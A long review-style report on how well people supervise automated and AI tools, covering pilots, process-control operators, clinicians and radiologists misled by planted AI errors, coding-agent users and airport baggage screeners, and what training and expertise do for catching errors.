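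Mumaw and colleagues describe a children's hospital programme that points to the same conclusion. Researchers studied 80 unsafe emergency transfers of children from ordinary wards to intensive care and found five warning signs that staff had overlooked. The hospital taught staff about these signs, gave them a checklist and introduced frequent team reviews. A year later, such transfers had fallen by almost half. The programme changed so many things at once that nobody can tell how much the teaching contributed.

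Trainers apparently cannot teach people where to look from moment to moment. Mumaw and colleagues found no evidence that training people to follow a set pattern of eye movements works, and one well-informed attempt failed. That attempt also showed, by accident, that teaching people how the system worked was associated with large improvements in performance. Researchers have not found a pattern of eye movements across a full cockpit that distinguishes experts from other pilots. Skilled pilots seem to have an expectation of what each instrument should show, which guides what they check next and makes a wrong value stand out.

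Experienced pilots say they learned much of how to monitor a flight on the job. Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023), in *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, interviewed a dozen pilots from six American airlines about how they monitor a descent. One strategy was to notice, before the descent, that the autopilot is in a mode that won't start it, and to tell the other pilot that the mode needs changing. One pilot, who had forgotten to switch off the landing lights on the previous flight, asked his colleague to watch for that on the next one. Their airlines had not taught them the strategies they described.

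Billman and colleagues turned these habits into a teachable cycle of asking what the aircraft will do next, looking for the information that answers the question, and deciding whether to act. An exploratory training study based on the interviews found modest but reliable gains. It compared the same pilots before and after training, so some of the gain may have come from taking the test twice. The researchers had since built an online course around the cycle but had not yet tested it.

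### Attention training in process control

Operators of refineries and power plants, like the volunteers with the gauges, have to watch many readings while doing other work. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues tested whether training in how to divide attention helps. They used a version of the simulated life-support system from the Berlin experiments. Forty technical students, all new to the system, trained for about three hours and were tested immediately afterwards, two weeks later and six weeks later.

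The students learned to handle five faults by one of three methods:

- one group drilled each fault repeatedly, following the same steps;
- another practised the faults while concentrating on one part of the job at a time, alternating between keeping the readings in range and finding the cause;
- the last group did the same, but the instructor also froze the simulation from time to time, asked what a reading showed and what it meant, and discussed the answers.

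In the third method, trainees practiced answering the questions a supervisor should be asking herself. Yet when the researchers froze the simulation during the later tests and asked similar questions, the three groups did equally well, so the extra training had not made people more aware of the system's state than drill had.

It did seem to affect how they dealt with faults. Students who had drilled were better at diagnosing the faults they had practised, while those who had answered questions did relatively better on new ones. This pattern met the usual 5% standard of statistical significance for the speed of diagnoses, but for their accuracy it met only a lenient standard that accepts a 10% risk of a chance result. As in the autopilot experiments, the training that gave the best results on familiar problems was not the best preparation for unfamiliar ones.

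Because every student received some training, the experiment cannot show whether any of the methods improved awareness. The students also knew that each 45-minute test would contain faults, so they had good reason to stay alert. Six weeks after training, they could still show what they knew about the system, but the tests did not measure whether they would have kept checking it through six weeks of ordinary work.

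## What short courses on AI do for clinicians

A clinician can read a chatbot's diagnosis carefully and still not notice that it is wrong, because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations, or made-up statements, in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and the group did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher.

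Knowing how language models fail might help clinicians, as might more medical knowledge. Short courses in AI literacy typically explain how the models produce text, what mistakes they make, how to word a request and how to check the answer.

A short course on AI can teach physicians to check an AI's answer against the case notes. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. ChatGPT suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves, and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, points out that the physicians working on the case had never received an electromyogram. A physician who knows what the antibodies mean can reject the diagnosis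 on medical grounds, but even one who has forgotten can find the invented test by comparing the answer with the case notes. The course would probably help much less with a wrong diagnosis that cites only real findings.

### Twenty hours of training and three planted errors

The ALS diagnosis was a deliberate error planted in a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran in the summer of 2025. The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

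The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half had access to error-free recommendations, and the other half to recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They scored the diagnoses the physician had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

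| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the cases with errors fell by about 40 points.

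Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to automation bias after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points overall instead of 14, which would mean the course halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. Ashoo interprets the trial as finding that the training made no difference to automation bias, but that conclusion would require an untrained group.

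### Misleading advice or missing help

It is also unclear how much of the 14-point gap came from misplaced trust. A physician who rejects a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT still has to solve the case without its help, while one in the other group has been given the right answer.

Good AI advice can raise physicians' scores substantially. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with training in language models worked on up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good advice helped as much in the later trial, losing it on three of the six cases would lower the average by about 14 points, even if the physicians rejected every planted error. This estimate is rough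 because the later trial may have used easier cases, but it shows why a third group with no AI advice would have been useful.

In two other studies, people were less accurate with bad AI advice than with no advice. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 111 pre-clinical medical students answered 25 exam questions. Students who saw plausible but misleading AI explanations were less accurate than students without AI, and tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Bihorac cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level. Misplaced trust therefore probably explains part of the Lahore gap, although the group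 averages do not show how much.

In the earlier Lahore trial, however, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it, so the physicians had left much of its good advice unused. A course that only made them warier could lead them to use even less of it.

The 27.5-point gain in that trial also does not show that the course worked, because the trial did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the reasoning of American physicians, but their trial did not make that comparison either. The two trials also used different models and took place in different countries, so the Lahore course may not explain the difference between their results.

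### Trained and untrained users

Two experiments in schools compared pupils with and without training. The results may not carry over to physicians, who know far more about their subject than the pupils did about theirs.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other group spent about four minutes reading a longer version that also explained how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely. All the pupils then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

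Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. The rejection rates below refer to the suggested prompts, not the chatbot's answers.

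| | Length of training | Rejected bad items: untrained | Rejected bad items: trained | Rejected good items: untrained | Rejected good items: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru (ChatGPT's recommendations) | About 4 minutes | 44% | 51% | 19% | 37% |
| Clerc and colleagues (suggested prompts) | 2 hours | 33% | 49% | 21% | 26% |

The text made the Estonian pupils more suspicious of the recommendations but no better at judging them. The rise in their catch rate could easily be chance, but the rise in false rejections was statistically significant. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 0.7 for the untrained pupils and 0.4 for the trained ones. The criterion c was about 0.5 for the untrained pupils and 0.15 for the trained ones, which means the trained pupils rejected recommendations on weaker evidence. They took no longer to decide, so they do not seem to have examined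 the recommendations more thoroughly.

Pupils who caught an error often still failed to solve the puzzle. Across both groups, pupils rejected 48% of the wrong recommendations but found the right answer in only 15% of those puzzles.

The French workshop had more encouraging results. Trained pupils rejected many more of the poor prompts and only slightly more of the good ones. Average d′ was 0.53 with training and 0.28 without, although the difference was not statistically significant. The training had a clearer effect on follow-up questions, which trained pupils asked 59% of the time after accepting a poor prompt, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. Trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher final marks (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3).

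The workshop may have done better than the text because it was about 30 times as long or because it included practice. The groups may also have differed from the start, since Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test.

Other experiments with short texts and warnings have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced over-reliance on AI, and another in which it helped to warn people that an AI does worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. That warning described a specific weakness, so it was closer to teaching an error pattern than to urging general caution. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* summarises image-classification experiments in which telling people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

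### Knowledge and confidence

Courses can change what people know, or think they know, without making them better at catching errors. The Estonian pupils who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they accepted about as many wrong recommendations as the control group.

Many studies of AI literacy do not measure whether people can catch errors. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. People who saw either one knew more about ChatGPT, trusted it less and were less inclined to ask it risky health questions. Asking fewer risky questions may prevent harm, but the trial did not test whether people could recognise a bad answer. Ong and colleagues also describe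 a year-long survey of 372 senior medical students, in which greater use of AI under supervision was associated with higher self-rated AI literacy and critical thinking.

Such ratings can mislead. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict their behaviour with the chatbot or their marks. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did.

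Some evidence suggests that clinicians who know more about AI follow its recommendations less. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were "extremely familiar". But the study did not assign clinicians to learn about machine learning, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Following AI less is also not necessarily better, since its recommendations may be correct.

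Medical students can sense that an AI has influenced them without knowing whether it has helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students who had not yet begun hospital placements a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change.

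Students who started with the lowest accuracy benefited most from the chatbot. Because all the students had attended the lecture, the exercise does not show whether the lecture prevented any mistakes. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a teacher-led discussion after the case, where students could learn which of their changes were for the worse.

### Confidence signals for physicians

Physicians may also catch more errors if the screen shows them which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians had training in AI. According to the trial's listing on the website DecenTrialz, they needed at least ten hours, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers.

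Every physician received the same kind of recommendations on six cases, three of which had serious errors planted in the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions and a rating of the recommendation for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

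This is evidence for changing the display, because both groups had training and only the display differed. The experiment did not test the effect of another ten hours of teaching. It also does not show that the physicians became better at recognising errors themselves, since the lights provided a second assessment that the control group lacked. Researchers would have to test the physicians again without the lights to find out whether they had learned anything.

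The case ratings can show a physician which of the six recommendations are wrong, whereas a benchmark score shows only how much to trust ChatGPT on average, which may make her stricter or more lenient. Because the physicians saw both, the trial cannot separate their effects, but the ratings seem the more likely source of any improvement in the physicians' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

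The lights may be less helpful in ordinary practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and give the wrong answer a green light.

A reassuring sign on the screen can do harm if it appears beside wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the model's answers came with a supporting citation and some did not:

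| | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians were much more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, when it came with a citation. If we count wrong advice they resisted as caught errors and correct advice they did not adopt as false rejections, d′ falls from about 1.0 without a citation to 0.35 with one. The comparison is rough because the two rows cover different starting points and the questions with citations may have differed from the rest.

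Adding more information to the display may not help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with one display and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the same calculation, d′ was between 0.3 and 0.4 with both displays. People were more willing to follow the AI with the second display but barely better at telling when it was wrong.

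## How much subject knowledge a supervisor needs

Courses on AI teach people how a tool works and where it tends to fail. A supervisor also has to recognize when a particular answer is wrong, which usually takes knowledge of the subject. Some argue that a working knowledge is enough, because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Others argue that the most dangerous errors look plausible, so only someone with deep expertise will notice them.

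Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers know the right answer for each image and can compare beginners with specialists.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A program suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

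When an AI suggested the right category for a mammogram, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it suggested the wrong one, the inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and even the very experienced only 45.5%. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That group had only five radiologists, compared with 11 in each of the others.

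The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions and made them wrong far more often than those of the systems hospitals use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. No patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it is also unclear how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. The 80% figure includes the help they got from correct suggestions, so the drop overstates the harm done by the wrong ones.

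People may be misled as easily by other people as by AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Before and after specialist training

A newer experiment suggests that a few years of training can make a large difference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training to become radiologists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

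The residents read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the scan and an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. They then chose a BI-RADS category and decided what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one of them.

The junior residents decided correctly what to do next 77.3% of the time with sound estimates and 45.3% of the time with misleading ones. The senior residents' results barely changed, falling from 90.7% to 89.3%.

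Both experiments allow an estimate of the supervision measure d′ if a right answer despite a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error and a wrong answer despite a right suggestion counts as a false rejection.

| Readers | Right answer despite wrong suggestion | Wrong answer despite right suggestion | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 0.2 |
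| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 0.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: years 1–3 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 0.6 |
| Years 4–5, after breast rotation | 89.3% | 9.3% | 2.6 |

These values are rough and probably too low, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose a different wrong answer. Even so, the senior residents resisted more of the misleading estimates and made fewer mistakes when the estimate was sound, which indicates that they had not simply become more sceptical.

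The residents did much better than radiologists with 15 years of experience, but their task was easier in three ways. The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so they clashed sharply with the case. The residents also read descriptions of the scans, so they did not have to find anything in an image. Finally, they had to choose a sensible next step, which is less demanding than choosing the exact category.

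Even when residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a misleading estimate from the AI, they followed it on what to do next in 19.4% of cases.

### Students, nurses and paediatricians

Wrong advice also did more harm to beginners in other fields. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 radiography students with 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each participant looked at X-rays from three examinations of the arm or hand, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

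Correct advice from the AI helped students and radiographers about equally, raising their accuracy by 13.0 and 14.7 percentage points respectively. Wrong advice lowered accuracy more among students (9.6 points) than among radiographers (4.3 points). Students also said more often that the AI had changed their minds (33% of the time, against 19% for radiographers). The radiographers were more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

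The contrast was starker among clinicians assessing children for autism, though the numbers are tiny. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four sets of case notes each. For two of the sets, a program highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested whether the child had autism.

| Correct decisions | Still in medical training | Training completed |
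|---|---|---|
| Program wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Program right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The fully trained clinicians may have been too ready to dismiss good advice, but a difference of two decisions could easily be chance.

In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The program suggested that the child did not, and four of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion decided wrongly. Three of the six who worked without the program also decided wrongly, so its suggestion may not have been the main reason. Nineteen of the 21 clinicians thought most people would learn to use the program very quickly. They may be right about running it, but the trainees could not reliably tell when it was wrong.

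The knowledge that protects people from accepting wrong AI recommendations may be quite narrow. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 210 German nurses and physicians to look for maceration, a softening of the skin around a wound caused by moisture. They judged six photographs without help and six with an AI that was wrong half the time. Participants with a certificate in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without one agreed with 46%. The gap between physicians and nurses was only about two percentage points, although it grew to nine after the researchers adjusted for other differences, including the certificate.

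This suggests that a nurse with specialist training in wounds may supervise such a tool better than a physician without it. But people chose whether to take the certificate, and those who did may already have been more interested in wounds or better at judging them.

### Errors that mislead specialists

Specialists seem to be good at dismissing a tool's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists with a commercial AI that looks for bulges in the brain's arteries (aneurysms). The radiologists read 20 scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

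Three of the readers were residents with 6 to 12 months of experience in brain imaging. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 judgments that the places it had wrongly marked contained no aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in only seven. For three qualified radiologists with two to three years in brain imaging, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. For three specialists, it was 19 with and without the AI.

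The beginners also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But at the places the AI wrongly marked, they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and nine times without it. A hospital might accept those extra scans to avoid missing an aneurysm.

Experts are more vulnerable when the AI fails to mark something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the English breast-screening programme assess 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at fewer points per second in these images.

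The same readers correctly cleared 39% of mammograms with false alarms when they used the AI, compared with 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think people may dismiss the AI's false alarms but overlook what it misses.

Another explanation is that the readers followed the AI in both cases. The AI rated suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked anything that scored 10 or more. On one normal mammogram that AuntMinnie describes, none of the AI's marks scored above 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged something as suspicious without the AI, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them, just as the absence of a mark did on the missed cancers.

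The size of the effect is uncertain because the AI was wrong on nearly half of the 60 cases and the readers always used it in the second round. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert will search an image as thoroughly with an AI as without one.

Evidence that looks sound can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, though 33 of the 46 had worked for at least four years since their residency. They had judged for themselves whether each citation supported the AI's answer. However, only 48 of their decisions tested their resistance to wrong advice.

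Trusting the citations was a reasonable strategy. Three physicians rated 192 questions, and the AI was right on 93% of those where most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest. But these figures imply that 11 of its 24 wrong answers had an apparently supporting citation. A source can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and noticing this takes closer reading.

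Small errors are hard to notice for a similar reason. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but believable. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of these cases, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. The least experienced were the most susceptible, though each experience group had only two members.

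### Working knowledge and coding agents

The strongest case for working knowledge comes from software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

The scale measures knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert. She might know exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

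A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions that involved similar work of similar value:

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
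| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deeper expertise added little. Knowing how to program also made only a small difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they more often say when they are satisfied.

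These figures measure whether people got what they wanted, not whether they caught errors. A session can count as a success because the agent made no mistakes or because the user approved a result without noticing a flaw. Anthropic could not see whether people later used the code or threw it away.

The expertise ratings are also partly circular. The model based them on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. Someone who checks and corrects the agent's work is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, so the analysis cannot show that subject knowledge makes people better at checking.

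Some of the gap may also reflect how the model classified work as successful. For example, it counted saving finished work in a version-control system as evidence of success, and a novice may not know how to do that. The gap was smaller on the looser measure of at least partial success.

### Which errors need an expert

The two positions apply to different errors. The accountant can see that a total is wrong without understanding the code that produced it, but she would probably miss a security flaw in that code. Most of the professional software testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission requests approved a dangerous command despite having the relevant knowledge, so expertise doesn't help a supervisor who isn't paying attention.

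Sánchez suggests that how much a supervisor needs to know depends on how hard the AI's answer is to check. A radiologist can check a spot the AI marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient from scratch. None of the studies in his review tested this idea directly, but it would explain why working knowledge is enough to catch some errors and not others.

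| The tool's error | Knowledge likely to be needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts the records | Little, if the supervisor compares the two | The invented muscle test in the ALS diagnosis |
| It is far from the right answer | Working knowledge | Senior residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues |
| It is a false alarm at a marked place | A few years in the specialty | Readers in Kim and colleagues |
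| It is slightly wrong or has convincing support | Deep expertise, which may still fail | The shifted mammogram ratings and the dermatology citations |
| It leaves something out | Deep expertise and an independent search | Screening readers in Taib and colleagues |

An AI can also make up for some missing expertise. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, cites a 2026 study in which AI assistance brought general radiologists' detection of breast cancer closer to specialists'. A hospital without a breast specialist might therefore do better with a general radiologist and an AI than with the radiologist alone. But the result concerns how many cancers the radiologists and the AI found together, so it does not show that the radiologists could catch the AI's mistakes.

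As tools improve, obvious errors may become rarer and the remaining ones harder to see. Suppose a tool makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a supervisor with working knowledge catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 76 of the 100. If an update leaves only 10 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones, she catches 12 of the 25. Her catch rate falls from 76% to 48%, although her skills have not changed. She misses fewer errors (13 instead of 24), but catching most of those 13 would take an expert.

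### How long working knowledge takes

Working knowledge of medical imaging seems to take years to acquire. Kim and colleagues found that false alarms strongly influenced residents with up to a year in brain imaging, but had much less effect on radiologists with two or three years in brain imaging and at least five in radiology overall. The residents who resisted misleading risk estimates were in their fourth or fifth year.

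The senior residents had completed a breast-imaging rotation, but they also had more general experience than the juniors, so it is hard to say which part of that time mattered. If the rotation made most of the difference, a beginner might need months of the right practice instead of four years. The wound-care certificate also suggests that people can learn a narrow task faster than a whole specialty, but Kücking and colleagues do not give the length of the course. Anthropic rated expertise in single sessions and did not measure how long people took to reach the intermediate level.

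All these studies compared different people at one point in time. Fifth-year residents may have been more capable from the start, and some weaker beginners may have left. A teaching hospital could get a better answer by testing the same residents every few months, starting in their first week, on a mix of scans that the AI read correctly and scans with planted AI errors.

Until someone does this, an employer who needs a supervisor soon will usually do better to choose someone who already knows the subject and teach her the tool. The accountant had already spent years learning how accounts should balance when she first used a coding agent.

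## Sorting alarms in security work

Radiologists seem to need years to gain a working knowledge of medical images, but airport security screeners, who search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and bombs, learn much of what they need in months. Some screeners work without automatic help, while others supervise a program that puts a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. Most of the training research studied screeners who work without help, so it shows how quickly people learn to search the images. Only a few experiments have tested how well they then supervise a tool.

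Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for break-ins, have a similar job. They review a stream of alerts from detection software and decide which ones point to a real attack.

### Learning to read an X-ray image

A screener has a few seconds to decide whether a bag is harmless or needs a search by hand. Many objects look different in an X-ray image than in real life, and few people have seen a homemade bomb.

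Much of the research on training comes from the psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues, who tested a program called X-Ray Tutor. It shows a bag for 15 seconds, and the learner decides whether it contains a threat. She immediately finds out whether she was right and can look at a photograph of any threat. The first threats appear in an easy view. As she improves, the program rotates them, hides them behind other objects and puts them in more cluttered bags. Schwaninger also chairs CASRA, a research centre that has supplied versions of the program for experiments, so tests by an independent group would carry more weight.

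In an early study, Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) found that this kind of training produced large gains in d′. Here d′ measures how well a screener tells bags that contain a threat from harmless ones, not how well the screener detects a tool's errors.

In *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues followed 97 screeners at a European airport through two training periods of about four months each. The screeners averaged at least one 20-minute session a week, or about 12 hours in all. They improved most at detecting bombs, which had been much harder for them to detect than guns. By the end, they detected bombs almost as well as guns and needed less time to find a threat. Their d′ rose mainly because they found more threats, while the number of harmless bags they rejected changed little. The researchers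 did not publish the scores for security reasons.

All 97 screeners used the program, so part of the gain may have come from taking the same test three times. A study of 372 screeners at two other European airports had comparison groups, which practised with other training programs. Everyone was supposed to train for about 20 minutes a week. After six months, one airport's comparison group had not improved, and the other's had improved only a little. The X-Ray Tutor groups improved a great deal, mostly in the first three months, during which they trained for only four or five hours.

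Regular practice therefore achieves little if the practice material is poor. The other programs had fewer threats, showed them from fewer angles and did not adapt to the learner. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered. The researchers also had to rely on the airports' reports of how much the comparison groups had trained.

### Where the gains level off

The largest study covered 5,717 screeners over four years. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) report in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* that the screeners' detection improved along a logarithmic curve, with large gains up to about 50 hours of training. On such a curve, every doubling of practice adds the same amount, so going from 25 to 50 hours helps as much as going from 5 to 10. A screener would need another 50 hours to gain that much again.

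At 20 minutes a week, a screener takes almost three years to accumulate 50 hours. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, and a screener who did only that would need just over four years.

Experienced screeners can still have a lot to learn. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006), in *The role of recurrent CBT for increasing aviation security screeners' visual knowledge*, studied 334 screeners who had worked for seven and a half years on average. Over the next two years, most of them trained at least twice a week for 20 minutes, or roughly 70 hours. They took two tests before and after:

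- one contained all kinds of prohibited items in an easy view, and d′ rose by 85.0%;
- the other contained only guns and knives, some of them rotated, partly hidden or in cluttered bags, and d′ rose by 22.7%.

If a screener starts with a d′ of 1.0 on both tests and always rejects 10% of harmless bags, these percentages mean that the share of threats she finds would rise from 39% to 72% on the first test, but only to 48% on the second.

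Hardmeier and colleagues conclude that training mainly teaches people what prohibited items look like. They think coping with rotation and clutter depends more on aptitude, and that airports should therefore test applicants for it. But screeners already tended to know guns and knives best, so they had less to learn about them. In Michel and colleagues' study, screeners did improve substantially on threats shown from difficult angles, although they still found these harder than threats shown from easy ones.

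### Threats that were not in the training

The study at two airports also tested whether people could find threats they had not practised on. Half of the threats in the test came from X-Ray Tutor's library, and the other half were similar in shape but not in the library. In the first three months, scores on the practised threats rose by 1.2 standard deviations at one airport and 1.8 at the other. Scores on the similar ones rose by 0.9 and 1.2, so most of the gain carried over.

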